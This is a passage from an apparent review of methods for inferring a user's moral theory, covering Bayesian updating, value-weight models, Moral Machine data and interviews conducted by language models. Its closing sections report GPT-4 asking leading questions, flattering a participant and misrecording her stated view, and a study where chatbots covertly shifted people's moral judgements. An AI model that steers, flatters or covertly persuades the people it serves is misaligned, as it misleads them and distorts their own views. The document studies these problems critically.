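| Utilitarianism | Do whatever leaves everyone best off overall, counting each person the same. | Her colleagues would have to do her work, which would cost them more than she would gain. |
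| Egoism | Do whatever is best for you in the long run. | It could come back to hurt me. |
| Divine command theory | Do what God commands and never do what God forbids. | God forbids lying. |
| Kantianism | Do only what you could want everyone to do, and never use a person merely as a tool. | I couldn't want everyone to lie whenever it suited them, and I would be tricking her boss. |

All four theories can give the same answer in this case, so only the user's choice of reason can distinguish them. The reasons are also easier to understand than the general principles, because they mention people and events that the user has just read about.

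Many people would accept several of these reasons at once, so the tool could remove them one at a time. It could ask whether the message is still wrong if it is a quiet day and nobody has to cover for her, and then if nobody could ever find out. If the answer is still yes, neither the burden on colleagues nor the risk to herself was essential. The tool could then add that the boss has told his staff he gives a day off to anyone who says they are ill, and doesn't care whether it's true. A Kantian should now see little wrong with the message, since it tricks nobody and everyone could send it. A believer who thinks God forbids every false statement should still object.

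Before using such wording, a designer should ask moral philosophers whether each sentence fits its theory, and ask ordinary users to explain it in their own words. The options should also include "none of these". Verheyen and Peterson's students chose it only 3% to 4% of the time, but their cases had been picked to suit the principles offered.

A tool can also test for a principle without stating it. *Sensitivity to Moral Principles* (Bostyn, 2021) examines how sacrificial decisions relate to people's sensitivity to three distinctions: whether harm comes from acting or from failing to act, whether it is intended or a side effect, and whether it involves physical contact. Researchers can measure such sensitivity by changing one feature of a case and seeing whether participants' verdicts change, so participants do not need to understand a principle or know that they follow one. The three distinctions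 are much narrower than a moral theory, and none of them would identify an egoist or a believer in divine commands. But the same approach could work with features that separate Genet's theories, such as who benefits or whether God has forbidden the act.

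## Inferring a theory from a series of choices

Matching a person's answers against a list of predicted verdicts gives a label, but no measure of how sure anyone should be of it. A tool can provide one by keeping a probability for each moral theory and revising them all after every answer. The probability rises for theories whose holders would probably have given that answer and falls for the others. The rule for the revision is Bayes' theorem:

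$$P(T \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(a \mid T')\,P(T')}$$

Here *P*(*T*) is the probability of theory *T* before the answer, and *P*(*a* | *T*) is the chance that someone who holds *T* would give answer *a*. The sum covers every theory on the list, so the revised probabilities add up to 100%.

### Two answers from one user

Suppose a tool starts by giving each of Genet's four theories a 25% probability. It assumes that people give an answer that conflicts with their own theory 10% of the time, perhaps because they misread the question.

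The user pushes the man in a footbridge case where only a utilitarian would push. For utilitarianism, 0.25 × 0.9 is 0.225, and for each of the other three theories, 0.25 × 0.1 is 0.025. The four products add up to 0.3, so the probability of utilitarianism rises to 0.225 / 0.3, or 75%.

The user then keeps some money that a utilitarian would give away and an egoist would keep. The other two theories permit either choice, so the tool assigns a 50% probability that a person who holds one of them keeps the money.

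| | Start | After the push | Chance of keeping the money | After keeping the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 25% | 75% | 10% | 32% |
| Egoism | 25% | 8% | 90% | 32% |
| Divine command theory | 25% | 8% | 50% | 18% |
| Kantianism | 25% | 8% | 50% | 18% |

The tool now has little more information about the user's theory than it had at the start, which is reasonable because each theory fits at most one of the answers well. If it had stopped after the push, it would have assigned utilitarianism a probability of 75%. The order of the answers doesn't affect the result, which is correct only if the user's views stayed the same between the two questions.

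The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Equal ones probably overstate the chance that a person is a utilitarian, because only about 5% of Kahane and colleagues' participants scored high on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. If the tool starts utilitarianism at 5% and divides the rest equally among the other theories, the push raises it only to 32%.

The calculation also treats every answer as new evidence. If the user chooses to push the man in a second footbridge case, the probability of utilitarianism rises from 75% to 96%, even if the cases differ only in the colour of the trolley. A designer should therefore vary the questions or give less weight to nearly identical ones.

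A harder problem is that the probabilities of the listed theories add up to 100% even if the user holds none of them. One user in the earlier six-case test gave the utilitarian answer to everything except the gift. With equal starting probabilities and a 10% error rate, utilitarianism gets 81%, egoism and divine command theory get 9% each, and Kantianism gets 1%. The tool would be fairly confident that the user is a utilitarian, which is wrong.

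Adding "none of these" as a fifth possibility barely helps if it predicts "yes" and "no" equally often. Utilitarianism still gets 67%, and "none of these" gets 18%. Adding a specific rival works much better. If the rival is a common-sense morality that predicts exactly those six answers with the same error rate, it gets 88% and utilitarianism falls to 10%. But a designer can add such a rival only after finding out which outlooks are common.

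### Learning how much other people count

A program can use the same kind of updating to estimate how much weight a person gives to various considerations, instead of choosing among four theories. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents such a method, developed to explain how children could learn morality from the few decisions they see adults make.

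The input is a set of choices that trade one person's welfare against another's. The output is a set of weights on six kinds of relationship: oneself, family, one's own group, people with whom one exchanges favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and all people. If *s* is the weight on oneself and *R* stands for welfare, the value of an outcome is

$$U = s\,R_{\text{self}} + (1-s)\sum_j a_j R_j$$

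where *a<sub>j</sub>* adds up the weights of every relationship that person *j* has with the decision-maker. The full model also allows for attachments to particular people.

Suppose Nomsa gives a weight of 0.4 to herself, 0.4 to family and 0.2 to all people. She can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 15. Her brother counts both as family and as a person, so his *a* is 0.6. Helping him has a value of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0.6 × 15 = 1.4, which is better than doing nothing. For a stranger, *a* is 0.2 and the value is −2.2, so she will usually refuse. Someone who sees both choices can infer that she favours her family, and choices with other amounts would show how strongly she favours them.

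Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated people in two groups. A simulated learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own family and group. It quickly worked out their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. The simulated people chose according to the model, so the test shows that the program can recover such weights if people have them, but not whether real people have them.

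The paper calls these weights a "moral theory", a term it uses broadly for any weighted set of principles about how to value others. Two of Genet's theories correspond to particular settings. An egoist puts all the weight on self. A utilitarian puts about 0.38 on self and 0.62 on all people, because every other person's welfare then counts for (1 − 0.38) × 0.62, or about 0.38, the same as their own. A tool could give a user one of these labels if their weights were close enough to its setting.

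No setting corresponds to Kantianism or divine command theory, because the model measures all value by someone's welfare. If a Kantian refuses to tell a profitable lie, the program can only infer that they care a lot about the person they would have deceived. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave rules of the form "do not X" for later work. Nomsa also fits none of the four theories, but a robot could learn quite a lot from her weights about how she wants it to treat her family.

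Even within the model, different weights can explain the same choices. Someone who helps a few outsiders may care about everybody, or may favour their own group and happen to like those outsiders. Weights can also depend on a person's role. In an example from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a parent may normally put their own child first but owes all the children equal care when chaperoning a school trip.

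### The Moral Machine and hierarchical models

The Moral Machine has collected tens of millions of real answers. A typical session has 13 scenarios. In each, a self-driving car must kill one of two groups, and the respondent chooses which. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including a girl, an old man, a female doctor and a dog, and some pedestrians are crossing illegally.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used these answers to estimate individual people's values. They translated the characters into 18 general features, such as "young", "female" and "doctor", and gave each respondent a weight for each feature. An outcome's value is the sum of the weights that apply to it. If *d* is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, the chance that the respondent chooses to swerve is

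$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

When the two outcomes have equal value, the chance is 50%, and when swerving is better by 2, it is 88%.

Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical model, which estimates the average weights of a group together with those of each member. It assumes that members resemble their group unless their own answers suggest otherwise. For a single weight, a simple version of the calculation is

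$$\text{estimate} = \frac{m/\sigma_g^2 + x/\sigma_x^2}{1/\sigma_g^2 + 1/\sigma_x^2}$$

Here *m* is the group's average, *σ<sub>g</sub>* is the standard deviation among its members, *x* is the value calculated from the person's own answers, and *σ<sub>x</sub>* is the standard error of *x*. Suppose a group's average weight on saving the young is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A member's few answers give 2.5, with a standard error of 1.0. The combined estimate is 1.3, much closer to the group's average than to the member's own value. If more answers still give 2.5 but reduce the standard error to 0.25, the estimate rises to 2.2.

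To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew groups of 4 to 128 people from a pool of 10,000 respondents. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. It predicted better than either a model that gave everyone the same weights or one that treated each person in isolation, and its accuracy improved as the group grew. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people answered faster when the model was more certain what they would choose, which suggests that the weights reflect how hard people found the choices.

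Using a group's data to estimate one person's views improves predictions on average, but makes them less accurate for people with unusual views. In the example, the program would at first treat someone who cares strongly about the young as nearly average. This is a serious problem for a tool that sets up one person's robot, because people with unusual views have the most to gain from choosing their own theory. The tool could show how much of each estimate comes from the group and ask more questions when that share is large.

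The output is a set of weights on features, and the same weight can result from different moral theories. Someone who favours doctors may be a utilitarian who expects them to save more lives, or may think doctors deserve a reward. The scenarios also don't involve the respondent's own interests or God's commands, so they do little to identify egoists or divine command theorists.

### Models named after theories

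In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) named their models of Moral Machine data after moral theories. They pooled about 15 million decisions on which of two groups of pedestrians to save. Their "Utilitarian" model adds up the values of the characters on each side. Their "Deontological" model penalises a side if the car must swerve to save it, or if its members are crossing illegally. A "Hybrid" model combines the two.

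These names fit the theories badly. The "Utilitarian" model estimates a separate value for each kind of character, so a male executive may count for more than an old woman, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone equally. Agrawal and colleagues later improved the combined model by adding principles about differences such as sex and age, which they call deontological. A preference for saving women before men can be stated as a rule, but few deontologists would accept that rule.

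The pooled data also cannot show what any individual thinks. A hybrid model could fit well because most people combine the two kinds of consideration, or because some people use only one and the rest only the other. Some of the data may be unreliable too. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 respondents chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. A neural network trained on the whole data set predicted roughly the opposite, and Agrawal and colleagues suspect answers like these are noise.

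A latent class model is better suited to telling whether individuals each mix several moral theories or different people hold different theories. It assumes that people belong to a few hidden classes, each with its own pattern of answers. A program estimates the size of each class and how its members answer, then uses Bayes' theorem to work out which class each person probably belongs to.

For example, a program might find that 60% of people belong to a class that accepts sacrifices 20% of the time, and 40% to a class that accepts them 80% of the time. An average over everyone would show only that people accept 44% of sacrifices. Someone who accepts two sacrifices out of three has a 73% probability of belonging to the more accepting class, and someone who accepts all three has a 98% probability.

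The program outputs a set of probabilities over classes that it found in the answers. These classes could include the common-sense morality that a list of four theories omits. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's four groups are a result of this general kind. A researcher must still choose how many classes to allow and decide what each one means.

### Learning a rule from cases

A program can also turn answers into a readable rule. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. The approach draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several prima facie duties, meaning duties that can conflict and override one another.

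They illustrate it with a care robot whose patient refuses to take medicine. The robot can accept the refusal or notify the doctor. Experts list the relevant duties: to prevent harm, to provide benefit and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a whole number for how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and the program looks at the differences between the two actions. It might learn that the robot should notify the doctor if either of these conditions holds:

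- Notifying scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm.
- Notifying scores at least 2 points higher on benefit and no more than 1 point lower on autonomy.

To find such a rule, the program starts with one so loose that it approves every action. It then tightens the rule's limits until the rule approves no action that people rejected. If the rule then misses some actions that people preferred, the program adds another set of conditions to cover them. Awad and colleagues favour this method over weights partly because the robot can easily explain a decision by citing the condition that applied and the cases it came from.

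The test used 16 Moral Machine dilemmas and about 15,500 answers from about 1,200 people. The dilemmas varied the number, sex and age of the people at risk and whether they were crossing legally. The program received the majority's choice in each dilemma. The majority always spared the people who were crossing legally, so a single condition about legality would reproduce all 16 choices. The learned rule also includes conditions about sex and age, which don't affect any of the 16 choices but could change what a car does in a new case.

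Awad and colleagues also describe a method that should produce a more compact policy. Their worked example uses answers they invented for an earlier demonstration instead of the majority's answers. The resulting rule approves both options in all eight dilemmas involving adults, although the paper claims that the rule never approves a rejected option. Even a readable rule therefore needs checking against the cases it came from. With the majority's answers, the same method would produce a rule requiring the car to spare the people crossing legally.

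The method learned what a majority chose, and possibly no single respondent always spared the people crossing legally. A designer could give it one person's answers instead, but inconsistent answers would then be a problem. The 16 dilemmas form eight pairs in which the same two outcomes change places. The car must swerve to spare a particular group in one dilemma and stay on course to spare the same group in the other. Someone who thinks the car should never swerve into anybody will therefore spare different groups in the two dilemmas. The six duties in the demonstration don't include avoiding a swerve, so no rule built from them can fit this person's answers, yet Rautenbach and Keet's train case would classify this person as a deontologist. Adding the missing duty would solve the problem, but the designer would first have to notice that it was missing.

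A rule that settles conflicts between duties is closer to a moral theory than a list of weights is, but it most resembles Ross's theory, which is not one of Genet's four. To obtain one of Genet's labels, a designer would have to include duties on which the four theories disagree, such as obeying God, and see which of these duties take priority under the rule.

### Choosing the next question

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues end by suggesting that a machine might learn faster by asking people about ambiguous cases. This is active learning, in which a program uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question. A common measure of how informative a question is uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer, in bits:

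$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The information a tool can expect from a question is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain if the tool already knew the user's theory. With a 10% error rate, the remaining entropy is *H*(0.1), or 0.47 bits.

Among the six cases, the gift separates utilitarianism from the other three theories. If each theory has a probability of 25%, the tool predicts a 30% chance of "yes" to the gift, and the expected information gain is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits. The lie that ends a quarrel and the phone call to your father each split the theories into two pairs, so the tool predicts a 50% chance of "yes" to each, and the expected gain from either is 0.53 bits. The tool will therefore start with these two cases.

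The common-sense user from earlier answers "yes" to both questions, which raises the probability of utilitarianism to 81%. A tool that stops at 80% would wrongly label this person a utilitarian before reaching the question about the gift. The user's refusal on that question would lower the probability to 32%, level with egoism and divine command theory.

The problem arises partly because the assumed error rate is too low for the phone call. Many people would phone their father out of ordinary affection, whatever their theory. If the tool assumes a 30% error rate for that case, the expected information falls to 0.12 bits, and after the lie it would ask about the gift or the double charge instead. Active learning therefore needs a realistic error rate for each question, and it should always include the isolating cases.

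### When random questions do as well

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to find out when active learning fails. The simulations resemble a study in which people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient might have waited five years and have three elderly dependents, while the other has waited one year and has none. A simulated user gives each feature a weight and chooses the patient with the higher weighted total.

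The output is again a set of weights, and Keswani and colleagues stress that adding up weights doesn't make someone a utilitarian. A person may rank a patient lower for past crimes because they think criminals deserve less, whatever the consequences.

The researchers compared random questions with two active methods. The boundary method picks the pair of patients that is hardest to separate under the current estimate. The Bayesian method picks the pair expected to give the most information, much as in the example above. Each simulated user answered up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers then checked how many of 1,000 new choices the estimated weights predicted. They averaged the results over 50 users for each set-up.

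Active learning usually assumes that preferences are stable, that the program uses the right kind of model, and that answers contain little noise. The simulations violated these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption broken | What the simulated user did | Active methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | Changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons | With 5 features, the Bayesian method often regained its lead. With 10 features and a later change, both methods were often no better, or worse |
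| Right kind of model | Decided by "if-then" rules instead of weights | With few features, both were no better or worse. With many, the Bayesian method was slightly better |
| Right kind of model | Let the weight of one feature depend on another | Better only if there were few such links |
| Right kind of model | Used information that the program didn't have | The lead shrank as more information was missing |
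| Little noise | Made random slips after weighing up the patients | The Bayesian method stayed ahead. The boundary method lost its lead when slips were large |
| Little noise | Weighed the features slightly differently each time | About the same at almost every level of noise |

Before a user's preferences changed, both active methods were always more accurate than random questions. Afterwards, they could be less accurate because their earlier questions had been chosen to refine estimates of weights the user no longer had. The old answers also continued to influence which questions came next, whereas random questions don't depend on earlier answers.

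These results come from simulated users with simple rules, so they cannot show how often active learning would fail with real people. They do show that the Bayesian method keeps its advantage when users make careless slips but loses it when their priorities vary from one question to the next. A tool that only counts contradictions cannot distinguish these two kinds of user. Real people sometimes answer the same kidney comparison differently on different days, so a designer should not assume that preferences are stable.

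Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving older ones less weight, which helps if people form their views while answering. They also suggest fitting a wider range of models, although this makes it harder to choose questions efficiently. Most of these remedies require the designer to know in advance which problem to expect. Repeating a few early questions at the end would help detect a change of view and would take little time.

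Active learning may be of little use for Genet's four theories, because it saves the most effort when a program must estimate many weights from a huge number of possible comparisons. A tool with six kinds of case and three versions of each has only 18 questions, and most users could answer all of them in one sitting. The tool could ask the questions in random order, leave a few answers out of the calculation, and check whether the inferred theory predicts those answers.

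## Interviews conducted by a language model

If people only give verdicts, ratings or choices among prepared options, we have to guess their reasons. In a conversation, they can explain themselves in their own words, and the interviewer can ask about anything they mention. This helps most when several moral theories agree about a case, as in the earlier example of lying for a friend. A tool for Genet has to work without a human expert. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation, can now conduct such interviews without one.

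### Kohlberg's interview and Rest's questionnaire

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began asking people to explain their moral judgments in the 1950s, and his method became the Moral Judgment Interview. In its best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz cannot afford the only drug that might save his dying wife, because the druggist charges ten times what it costs to make. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, and why. The interviewer then asks whether he should steal it if he doesn't love his wife, if the dying person is a stranger, or if the drug is for a pet.

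A trained scorer compares the reasons with a manual and places the person at one of several stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason from fear of punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages from other people's approval and the law, and those at the highest from rights and general principles. Whether the person thinks Heinz should steal hardly affects the placement. Someone who says he shouldn't because he would go to prison is at the lowest stage, and so is someone who says he should because he would get into trouble for letting his wife die.

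The stages do not correspond to Genet's theories. Utilitarian and Kantian reasons can both score at the highest stage, and Kohlberg treated an egoist's reasons as immature rather than as a rival theory. The follow-up questions are more useful than the scores. Asking about a stranger tests whether the person thinks everyone counts equally, and asking about a pet tests whether they think animals count at all, which is one of the attributes in Genet's record.

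These interviews take a long time to conduct and score. In the 1970s, Kohlberg's former colleague James Rest replaced them with a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. After each of six stories, people read twelve considerations, rate how important each one is, and rank the top four. The top choice earns four points, the second earns three, and so on, for a total of 60 points across the test. The main score is the share of points that went to considerations from the highest stages.

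People can recognise a sophisticated reason more easily than they can produce one, so some may choose whatever sounds impressive. Rest therefore included a few considerations that sound lofty but mean nothing, such as "whether the totality of the act exceeds its own significance" (an invented example). If someone gave 12 of their 60 points to such items, a researcher would probably discard their answers.

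A tool for Genet could borrow this idea. Seakgwa's third prototype offers a principle that includes the phrase "universally willable", and a user might choose it for how it sounds. Adding an empty option, such as "an act is right if it honours the full moral depth of its situation", would help identify users who choose this way.

### The steps of a model-led interview

A language model can ask open questions, as Kohlberg did, in an interview that runs automatically, like Rest's test. Here are the usual steps, with an invented user called Peter.

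1. **Open question.** The model asks Peter what he would do if a cashier gave him too much change. He would return it.
2. **Reason.** The model asks why. Peter says the cashier might have to make up the difference.
3. **Follow-up case.** The model changes the feature that Peter mentioned. Now the extra money comes from a machine in a large supermarket, and no employee will have to pay. Peter would keep it.
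4. **Summary.** The model writes, in plain language, that Peter returns money when a particular person would otherwise lose out.
5. **Correction.** Peter adds that he would return a large sum to anyone. The model revises the summary and may ask another question.

A fixed questionnaire cannot easily reproduce the follow-up case, because that case depends on the reason the person gives. Discussing reasons can influence later verdicts, so a tool should present its prepared cases before the interview begins.

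### An early trial with a loaf of bread

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call their version of this process generative active task elicitation. They tried it on three subjects, including when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. For the bread question, they recruited 121 people and divided them into four groups of about 30. In three groups, the language model GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes, using invented cases, yes-or-no questions or open questions. The researchers instructed it to keep questions short and avoid unexplained jargon. The fourth group wrote down their views without an interview.

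One participant would steal bread to feed their family but saw a problem with stealing it to get back at the company that made it. Another would not steal bread just because the shop was closed, since breaking in would cause damage.

Participants then judged new situations, and GPT-4 used each person's conversation or written statement to estimate the probability that they would answer "yes". An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person answered "yes" and 0.2 if they answered "no". All three kinds of interview led to better estimates than guessing without any information about the person. None was significantly better than the written statement, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest advantage.

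People who write such statements tend to overestimate how complete the statements are. Participants rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.4 out of 7 on average, but lowered the rating to 4.8 after seeing the test situations. Unexpected cases can therefore reveal views that people did not think to write down.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with language models instructed to answer as Kantians, utilitarians or egoists. On the moral topic, the methods that did well with these simulated people differed from those that did well with real people. Testing an interview only on models told to answer as Kantians is therefore not enough to show that it can identify real Kantians.

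### Moral graph elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited far more people, 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a son do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January carried. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. The whole procedure took a median of 15 minutes.

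The interview is meant to identify what a person pays attention to when making a choice and considers important for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you check that it is open for purely practical reasons, but you may also look for a place quiet enough for an intimate talk, which shows something you value. When a participant offers only a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 can ask what good it serves, when they last lived by it, or what someone they admire would notice in the same situation.

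GPT-4 turns each participant's answers into a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant can ask for changes. GPT-4 then writes stories in which a person moves from one card's value to another's, and participants vote on whether that person became wiser. The votes link the cards into a "moral graph", which had 85 values and 100 links in this trial. The graph is meant to guide a chatbot that many people share, so the process does not assign anyone a moral theory.

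Almost all participants (97%) finished with a card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. This is good evidence that ordinary people will accept a short conversation about values and recognise themselves in the result. It does not show that the cards are accurate, because Klingefjord and colleagues did not use them to predict participants' verdicts on new cases. A person may also feel well represented by a card that would suit nearly everyone.

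Two other results suggest that this could be part of the explanation. When a new card closely resembled an existing one, the program showed the participant the existing card instead, and 95% of participants felt that the card they had after this step represented them well. Participants also chose which cards it would be wise to apply to their question. They selected 38.2% of the cards from interviews about the same question and 38.3% of the cards from interviews about other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise to new situations. They may be right, but cards too vague to exclude anything would give the same result.

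A simple check is to show each user their own summary and someone else's, in random order. Suppose 89% accept their own and 80% accept the stranger's. Most of the approval would then have little to do with how well the summary fits the individual. If only 30% accepted the stranger's, the 89% would be much stronger evidence that the summaries capture what each person thinks.

In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month, and a language model then estimated their values from the conversations. At the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, but the estimates agreed only moderately with the participants' own answers to a standard questionnaire. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

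### Predicting people's answers from interviews

Some researchers have tested interviews more strictly by using them to predict answers that the interviewer never saw. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since revised the paper with newer models. An AI voice interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. A language model then imitated each person and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

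| Basis for the prediction | Share of survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Basic facts about people predicted their answers less accurately than people repeated those answers themselves, and the interview closed almost half of that gap. But two hours of conversation had no clear advantage over fixed survey questions. Using both was better than using either alone.

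Participants also played games in which they could share real money, keep it, or trust someone else with it. Their interview and survey answers together predicted their choices no better than basic facts about them did. The simulated people also chose the most profitable option more often than the real participants did. A tool that let a model answer moral questions on a user's behalf might therefore make some users look more egoistic than they are.

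*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested moral choices more directly. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, with ten open questions about different areas of their psychology and three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, including variants of the trolley case and choices about dividing money. Another model tried to predict these answers.

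It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. Given the uncertainty in these figures, the transcript could have improved accuracy by about three percentage points at most. For the 26 participants where the comparison was possible, accuracy was 40.2% with tailored follow-up questions and 39.4% with four fixed ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

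Su and colleagues had a third model search the transcripts for the cause of the errors. In 85% of the wrong predictions it examined, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality, since they raised the success rate for predicting people's self-reported Myers-Briggs type from 33% to 54%, but a model can't tell from a person's warmth and loyalty whether they would report a friend who had broken the law.

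These interviews asked about people's lives, not about cases like those in the test. Li and colleagues' much shorter conversations did improve predictions, probably because they dealt with the same question as the test. An interview meant to find a moral theory should therefore focus on moral cases and the person's reasons for each verdict. Its accuracy would still be unproven, because none of these trials asked a model to name a participant's moral theory and then checked the answer.

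### The words people use and the theory they hold

After the interview, a program has to classify the reasons the person gave. Language models seem fairly good at classifying single reasons. In a test reported in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the moral reasons that other language models gave for their decisions. Measured against human annotation, its precision (the share of its labels that were correct) was 0.845, and its recall (the share of the correct labels that it found) was 0.859. However, ordinary people's explanations are often shorter and less clear than those from language models.

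Even a system that sorts a person's reasons perfectly could get their theory wrong. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin object that the ETHICS benchmark equates deontology with rule-following, and the same objection applies to its links between utilitarianism and how pleasant a situation is, and between virtue ethics and character. Every plausible moral theory gives some account of rules, character and welfare. The theories differ in which of these they treat as fundamental and how they explain the others. A utilitarian can value honesty as a character trait because honest people tend to make others better off, whereas a virtue ethicist does not derive its value from anything else.

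The same everyday remark can therefore come from people with very different theories:

| Remark | Utilitarian explanation | Egoist explanation | Kantian explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's my duty to keep my word." | People are better off where promises are reliable. | Nobody will trust me if I break it. | I couldn't want everyone to break promises when it suited them. |
| "That would be a cruel thing to do." | Cruelty causes suffering. | Cruel people end up alone. | It would treat her as a mere tool. |
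| "He'd be so much happier." | His happiness counts as much as anyone's. | He'd be easier to live with. | I have a duty to help others. |

A believer in divine commands could make all three remarks too, and explain each as something God wants.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as philosophers, checked 100 of the benchmark's questions for each of the three theories. They disagreed with the official answer to 19% of the utilitarianism questions, and found that 17% of the utilitarianism questions and 8% of the deontology questions needed more context. Another 18% of the deontology questions could be answered without moral reasoning, just by knowing what is physically impossible. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise a user's theory.

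### A conversation about a headstone

A follow-up case can test what a person means by a word such as "duty". In this invented example, a dying neighbour gives Zanele some money, and she promises to spend it on his headstone. After his death, nobody else knows about the money, and the local clinic could use it to treat dozens of people. When the model asks what she should do, Zanele says she would buy the headstone because "a promise is a duty".

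A program that looked for vocabulary typical of each theory would now label her a deontologist. The model instead asks her why the duty holds even when the clinic would do more good. "If people broke their promises to the dying," she replies, "nobody could die in peace." Her reason is about the results of a general practice, and a rule utilitarian could give it.

The model then asks about a case without those results: "Suppose people were better off overall if everyone secretly broke promises like this to help a clinic. The dying never find out, and they die in peace. Would you still have to buy the headstone?" If Zanele said no, her duty would depend on consequences. She says yes: "He trusted me. I'd be cheating him." So for her, the promise is binding for some reason other than the good results of keeping promises.

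She might still believe that people must keep promises because God says so. The model asks whether breaking this promise would be wrong if God had never given any command about promises or lies, and she says it would. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation too, since an egoist would have thought about keeping the money.

The model now writes its summary: "You think you must keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good, because the other person trusted you. What have I got wrong?" Zanele answers that she would give the money to the clinic if a child would die without it.

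Zanele's correction is the most important part of the conversation because it shows that she thinks a serious enough need can override a promise. Kantianism may still be the closest of Genet's four labels, but W. D. Ross's theory of competing duties fits her better. If the model had asked "Is that right?" instead, she might have agreed, and the tool would have stored a stricter rule than the one she accepts. She might also reason differently about money or family, so the tool would need similar conversations on other subjects before it assigned any label.

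### Leading questions and flattery

The only complete conversation that Klingefjord and colleagues print shows how an interviewer can steer a participant away from her own view. The participant first writes that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder, then cites the commandment against killing. A tool based on Genet would count these answers as strong evidence of divine command theory.

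GPT-4's questions are instead about her experiences and feelings, and some of them suggest their own answers. One is whether consulting the Bible makes her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She replies in almost the same words that it does, so it is hard to tell whether this was important to her before the question.

The resulting card tells the chatbot to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agrees only if the user is a Christian, because encouraging other religions would violate her own. GPT-4 explains that the card concerns her personal values and asks again, but she refuses. It then asks whether the card is right for her own conversations with the chatbot. She answers "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanks her and ends the interview. The card never includes this restriction, although she states it three times.

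The interview method may favour some theories over others. Asking what good purpose a rule serves assumes that it has one. A utilitarian can answer easily, but someone who believes that God's command is reason enough has to invent a purpose or appear to have no answer. A more neutral question is "What, if anything, makes this rule right?"

Flattery creates a related problem. In the same conversation, six of GPT-4's ten replies after its opening question begin by thanking the participant, and another praises the significance of her "faith journey". Politeness encourages people to keep talking, but if a model praises thoughtful reflection and passes over plain obedience, people may learn which kind of answer earns praise.

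### How far an interviewer can change someone's views

A chatbot can change moral judgements as well as misreport them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and another four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

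| What the chatbot argued for | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| A more lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral conversations. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

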